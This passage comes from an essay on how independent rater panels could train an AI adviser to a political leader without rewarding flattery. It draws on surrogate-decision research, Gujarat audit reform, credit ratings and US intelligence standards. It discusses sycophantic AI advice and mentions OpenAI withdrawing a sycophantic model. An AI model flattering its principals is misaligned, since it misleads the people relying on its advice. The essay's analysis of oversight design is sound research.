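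In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) looked at which questions outsiders can answer consistently. They had 124 crowdworkers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and answer 18 questions about each from the film seeker's point of view. With about five raters per conversation, the average ratings had a reliability of 0.69 for the accuracy of the recommendations and 0.67 for their usefulness. Reliability was only 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for how human the conversation felt.

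Many of the 18 ratings also rose and fell together, as if the raters had formed one overall impression and used it to answer most of the questions. A panel's separate scores for accuracy, trust and usefulness may therefore contain less information than they seem to. Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the participants themselves, so their figures measure how much outsiders agreed with each other, not how well they judged the participants' experience.

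A panel can disagree with the principal without missing anything. If the prime minister is enjoying flattery, the panel ought to disagree with her, and a panel that reproduced her ratings exactly would be pointless. The low correlations that Numaya and colleagues found could mean that outsiders overlooked real faults and merits in the conversations, or that users had poor reasons for liking or disliking those conversations. To tell which, researchers would need another measure of quality, such as how well people decided afterwards.

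### The principal's own account

Research on surrogates gives a good reason to doubt that the person who knows most should do the judging. In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was based on surveys of the general public and took no account of the individual patient. In the same scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4%.

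These scenarios were easier than most, and the researchers had to decide how to apply the rule when a scenario was vague about the patient's chances. The rule will also fail for people with unusual wishes, which is when knowing the person ought to help most. Still, years of living with somebody gave surrogates no overall advantage over a rule of thumb. A panel that knew what most leaders want from an early election might judge the prime minister's interests about as well as her friends could.

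More information can also increase confidence more than accuracy. Clayton and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether discussing a patient's wishes helps surrogates predict them. In one study of 300 pairs, surrogates who had discussed end-of-life care in detail had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly, but a much larger study found no improvement. According to the research summary in *I Wish I Knew*, such discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. If a long briefing has the same effect on panellists, they will be more confident when they reject good advice.

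The principal is also the source of much of this information and may present it selectively, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose the founder is tired of the company and wants to hear that selling is wise. The founder tells the panel about the loan, and the panel gives the danger a probability q of being real. The chance of success is then 0.6 − 0.3q, and holding is worth 12 − 6q million dollars on average. Selling is better once q is above one third, so the founder can get the panel to favor selling without convincing it that the bank will probably call in the loan.

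None of these studies measured how far principals slant their accounts. But a leader who has already made up her mind has an obvious motive to mention the facts that support her decision, and whoever briefs the panel can influence its verdict. Hearing her side at length could also reduce the detachment that helps panellists reason about someone else's problem.

The parts of a principal's account that others can check deserve more trust than her interpretations. Somebody can read the founder's loan agreement, or ask the coalition partner whether it plans to leave. But if the prime minister says her finance minister opposes an early election out of personal ambition, she is interpreting his behaviour. A panellist who accepts a mistaken interpretation may judge the advice less accurately than one who never heard it.

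The prime minister is a better authority on her own aims, though she may be wrong about those too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably. Similarly, a prime minister who says in March that she could live with losing may feel very differently on election night.

A prime minister's tolerance for risk also affects other people. If the founder gambles, most of the money at stake is the founder's, but a prime minister who calls an early election also risks her colleagues' seats and policies that people voted for. Even if the panel knew exactly how much risk she was willing to take, it would have good reason to ask whether the advice took those people into account.

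## Can a panel stay independent of a principal who must brief it?

A panel often has to get facts from the prime minister, and she can steer panellists by choosing what to tell them. If she also chooses and pays them, she can pick people who already agree with her, and they will know that she decides whether they get more work. Cutting the panel off from her would remove that influence but leave panellists rating advice without context again. Auditors, credit rating agencies and intelligence analysts face similar problems, and panel designers can learn something from their experience.

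### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure emissions. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

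The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so that plants couldn't choose a lenient one, and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Technicians from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the technicians' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

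Near the end of the experiment, technicians also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The repeat readings showed that the old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the technicians found 59% over it. The auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the technicians found 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

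The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting better auditors. Some false reporting continued, though. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the technicians' readings.

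Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The fall came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But when the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers also warn that the gains might shrink over time, for example if technicians began colluding with auditors.

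Gujarat adopted the main reforms in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random across the state and plants pay a fixed fee. The plants still fund the audits but can no longer choose their auditor. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment, credits the reform partly to unusual local conditions. Courts were already monitoring industrial pollution, citizens were campaigning about it, and even the industries and auditors agreed that the old system wasn't working.

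### What would work for raters of advice

Much of this design would suit a panel. A body outside the prime minister's office could draw raters at random from a large pool and pay them the same amount however they rated the advice. The fee would have to cover the time needed to read the advice properly, because an underpaid rater, like an underpaid auditor, has a reason to skip the work.

Repeat readings are much harder to adapt to rater panels. A technician can return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, but a second group of political scientists who re-rate a memo can offer only another opinion, perhaps with the same biases as the first. Repeat checks would still work for factual questions, such as whether the memo quotes the polls correctly.

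Incentives also do less to correct honest mistakes. Gujarat's auditors could report the truth once they had an incentive to, but a panellist who is sincerely convinced by a reassuring memo is already reporting what they believe.

The plants cleaned up because a regulator could punish them, but nobody fines a prime minister for ignoring good advice. She may also outrank whoever runs the panel, so it would need a host she can't command, such as parliament or a court. She would have to accept that arrangement or be forced into it.

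Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its pollution controls for the visit and switch them off afterwards. A prime minister who knows which decision the panel will examine can similarly make the facts look better beforehand.

### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, which nobody can measure when the rating is issued. Two American agencies are useful to compare because they changed who paid them at different times. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

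When Moody's charged bond issuers and S&P did not, Moody's gave higher ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a good rating, as we would expect if payment caused the change. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

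A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after the change, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. The suggested reason is that a contract with the issuer helps the agency get information that isn't public. If both studies are right, the relationship that made S&P more generous also made it better informed. Working closely with the prime minister might affect a panel in the same way, so it would be better for the panel to accept her information but not her money than to cut her off entirely.

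Changing who pays the raters may only change the direction of their bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants rated companies for an agency paid by investors. They gave higher ratings when an important client stood to gain from a company's success, and lower ones when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's own investors were sophisticated, which suggests informed outside scrutiny helps.

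### The developer as paymaster

If the prime minister doesn't pay the panel, the AI developer probably will. The developer wants to sell its adviser, so it may prefer raters who don't make the adviser unpopular. It also wants consistent data, so it may prefer raters who agree with each other.

Developers publish little about how they pay raters, and there seems to be no public experiment on whether rewarding agreement makes panels more tolerant of flattery. Some quality checks favour agreement. The data company Scale, for example, tests workers against answers that trusted labelers agree on. This is a sensible way to catch careless workers, but it can also screen out people who disagree for good reasons.

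Paying for agreement could do more damage. Suppose a panellist earns $1 each time their choice matches that of a randomly selected colleague, and 60% of the panel honestly prefer answer A, which flatters the prime minister. A panellist who prefers the franker answer B can expect 40 cents for saying so and 60 cents for choosing A. If everyone in the minority gives in, the panel becomes unanimous and the developer's figures for inter-rater agreement look perfect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, honest votes would have given A a lead of 0.41 in reward, but unanimous votes set no upper limit on the lead. The minority would give in only if they knew what their colleagues think, but they would soon learn that from their pay.

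Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem because it compared each auditor with a fresh measurement and not with other auditors. A developer could similarly plant memos with a known fault, such as a misquoted poll, pay raters a bonus for spotting it, and pay a flat rate for everything else. The developer would also have to stop dismissing raters merely for disagreeing, since losing the job is a stronger penalty than losing a bonus.

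### Written standards in US intelligence

US intelligence agencies advise a president who has great power over them, but reviewers grade their reports against written standards, not by whether the president liked them. Congress ordered these reviews in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

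The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to be objective, work quickly enough to be useful, and draw on all available sources. They must not shape an assessment to support a particular audience, agenda or policy. It also sets nine standards of "tradecraft", or good analytic practice, including describing the quality of sources, separating evidence from assumptions, and considering other explanations. Words for probability have fixed numerical ranges, such as 55–80% for "likely".

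Some of these standards would help a panel. Analysts must explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones, so an adviser that opposed an early election in March and supported it in May would have to say what had changed. Analysts must also not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, so the standards would penalise the stock caution that panels may reward. Relevance to the reader is one of the nine standards, so a report can lose marks for being useless to the president, but not because the president dislikes what it says.

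*Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024) explains that ODNI grades a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each standard. The findings go to Congress and the agencies, and the agencies also run their own reviews. An ODNI ombuds confidentially hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure and may hold no other post at ODNI.

There is little evidence on how well this works. Bishop reports that scores have risen steadily, but the evaluators used the same scale that analysts were learning to satisfy, so analysts may have become better at analysis or only at meeting the standards. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) found that people with basic training could apply the standards fairly reliably, but did not test whether high-scoring reports are more accurate. According to Bishop, even many critics accept that the standards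 are better than what came before. None of this evidence shows whether the reviews make analysts more willing to contradict a president.

Recent events suggest that standards alone offer little protection. In 2025, an assessment by the National Intelligence Council, a senior group of analysts, contradicted President Trump's claim that Venezuela's leader was overseeing an invasion of the United States by the gang Tren de Aragua. According to a timeline in CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, Joe Kent, an aide to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, told the council to "rethink" the assessment. Ten days later he apparently wrote that it needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president.

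In May, Gabbard fired the council's acting head and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025).

Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that analysts are learning from firings and revoked security clearances to keep quiet. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, has said there is evidence that analysts hesitate to write about controversial topics (*US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, The Jerusalem Post). Himes is a political opponent of the president, and neither he nor Curlee measures how much analysts' reports have changed. But analysts have a clear incentive to keep quiet, and an ombuds who keeps complaints confidential can't do much to protect someone whose name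 is on an unwelcome report.

Unlike the AI adviser they rate, panellists have careers to protect. The prime minister could get the ratings she wanted by replacing a few of them, even if she left excellent rating criteria in place. Fixed terms would help, as long as she couldn't end them early.

### Three ways to divide the work

In one arrangement, the prime minister writes a briefing that both the adviser and the panel read, but only the panel's ratings are used in training. The briefing is her main way to influence the result. She should have to submit it before seeing the adviser's answer, so that she can't pick facts to support an answer she likes. An outside official could also check a random sample of briefings against the underlying documents. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, a leader who slanted ten briefings would have an 11% chance of none being checked. Checks catch false statements more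 easily than omissions, so her coalition partner or senior civil servants should be able to add what she left out.

Leaks are harder to prevent. Adding panellists makes ratings more reliable but also makes a leak more likely. If each panellist independently has a 1% chance of leaking a briefing, a panel of nine will leak it about 9% of the time and a panel of forty about 33% of the time. Developers could avoid much of this risk by training on old decisions whose facts are no longer sensitive, provided that panellists don't know how those decisions turned out. Capture is a smaller risk if someone other than the principal chooses and pays the raters, although people who read her account of events for years may come to share her views. Regular rotation would help with that, but it would also let more people see her briefings.

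In another arrangement, the prime minister rates how well an answer fits her stated aims, while the panel rates its accuracy and candour. The panel can then do part of its job without knowing her secrets. For example, it can check a claim about polls without hearing about the coalition. A one-sided briefing therefore does less harm, and a leak reveals less. But the panel still can't tell whether an answer is candid about a danger it has never heard of.

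The prime minister's score also rewards some flattery. Answer A may seem to fit her aims better simply because it agrees with her. If the developer adds the two scores, an answer that loses one point for candour and gains two for fit will end up with a higher total. It would be safer to reject every answer below a minimum for accuracy or candour, and use her ratings only to choose among the rest. She should state her aims in writing beforehand, so that she can't adjust them to suit the answer.

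Under strong optimisation pressure, this rule would favour the most pleasing answer that just passes, much as Gujarat's auditors reported plant emissions just under the legal limit. The panel would therefore have to set the minimum high enough that an answer that barely passes is still good advice.

The remaining option is to give a few raters security clearance and let them read the confidential material themselves. This is the best protection against one-sided briefing, because the raters don't have to rely on the prime minister's summary. A small group with a legal duty of secrecy should also leak less. But such a panel is the easiest to capture. Whoever can withdraw a clearance can remove a critic, and people with clearances often hope for more government work. They may also come from the same few agencies and share the same assumptions. Parliament could control the clearances, though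 many governments would resist that.

Old cases and a minimum standard for accuracy and candour seem most practical for routine training. Cleared raters would be more useful for occasional checks on current decisions, where a secret could change which advice is best and a wider panel would be too risky.

### Whose values does the adviser serve?

Even a perfectly independent panel faces the objection that its values would displace those of an elected leader. If panellists dislike political gambles, the AI adviser will discourage gambles, and the leader may wrongly think its caution reflects the polls. The problem is worse if a foreign company recruited the raters. It remains even if the panel's values are good, because the country didn't vote for them.

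The principal can still ignore the adviser, but that is not very reassuring, since advice that never influenced anyone would be pointless.

A better reply is that her approval is different from her values. Suppose she wants above all to finish her pension reform. An adviser trained on her approval may encourage an early election because she enjoys hearing that she will win, and she may lose the reform as a result. A panel that rewards an honest account of the danger serves her aim better than her own ratings do. This reply works when she and the panel disagree about facts, but the objection still applies when they disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

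The panel can also stay out of that second kind of disagreement by rating only accuracy and candour. Directive 203 takes a similar approach, since its standards don't depend on which policy a report favours. But rating candour isn't entirely neutral, because somebody has to decide which risks are important enough to mention. A panel that expects every memo to discuss the effect on smaller parties has taken a political position, even if each sentence in the memo is accurate.

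The principal's consent would resolve much of the remaining problem. She could approve the panel's criteria in advance and publish them. She would keep the right to change them openly for all future advice, but not to overrule a rating because she dislikes one answer. A leader who knows that she is prone to wishful thinking has good reason to accept such limits. She could still weaken the criteria, but only in public, where voters and opponents could object.

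### Leaders who reject the adviser

The prime minister can also stop using an adviser she dislikes. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users demanded it back, often because they missed its warmth. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The restored model was not the sycophantic version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and some people wanted it for reasons unrelated to flattery. But if ordinary subscribers can get a developer to reverse its choice of model, a head of government presumably can too.

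Leaders reject human advice as well. When President Trump was asked in June 2025 about the assessment that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, he replied, "Then my intelligence community was wrong", according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence* (2026). A president may doubt an assessment, and no system of review could or should force him to believe it. An adviser trained by a panel would be even easier to avoid, because a leader who finds it cold can open an ordinary chatbot on her phone.

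A slightly flattering adviser that she uses could therefore do more good than a frank one that she avoids. Suppose she decides well 50% of the time alone, 60% with a mildly flattering adviser and 80% with a frank one. If she consults the frank one on only a quarter of her decisions and makes the rest alone, she decides well 57.5% of the time, less than if she always used the flattering one. The frank adviser is better only if she consults it on more than a third of her decisions. She might use it more if she could choose its tone and the length of its answers, while the panel kept control over accuracy and candour.
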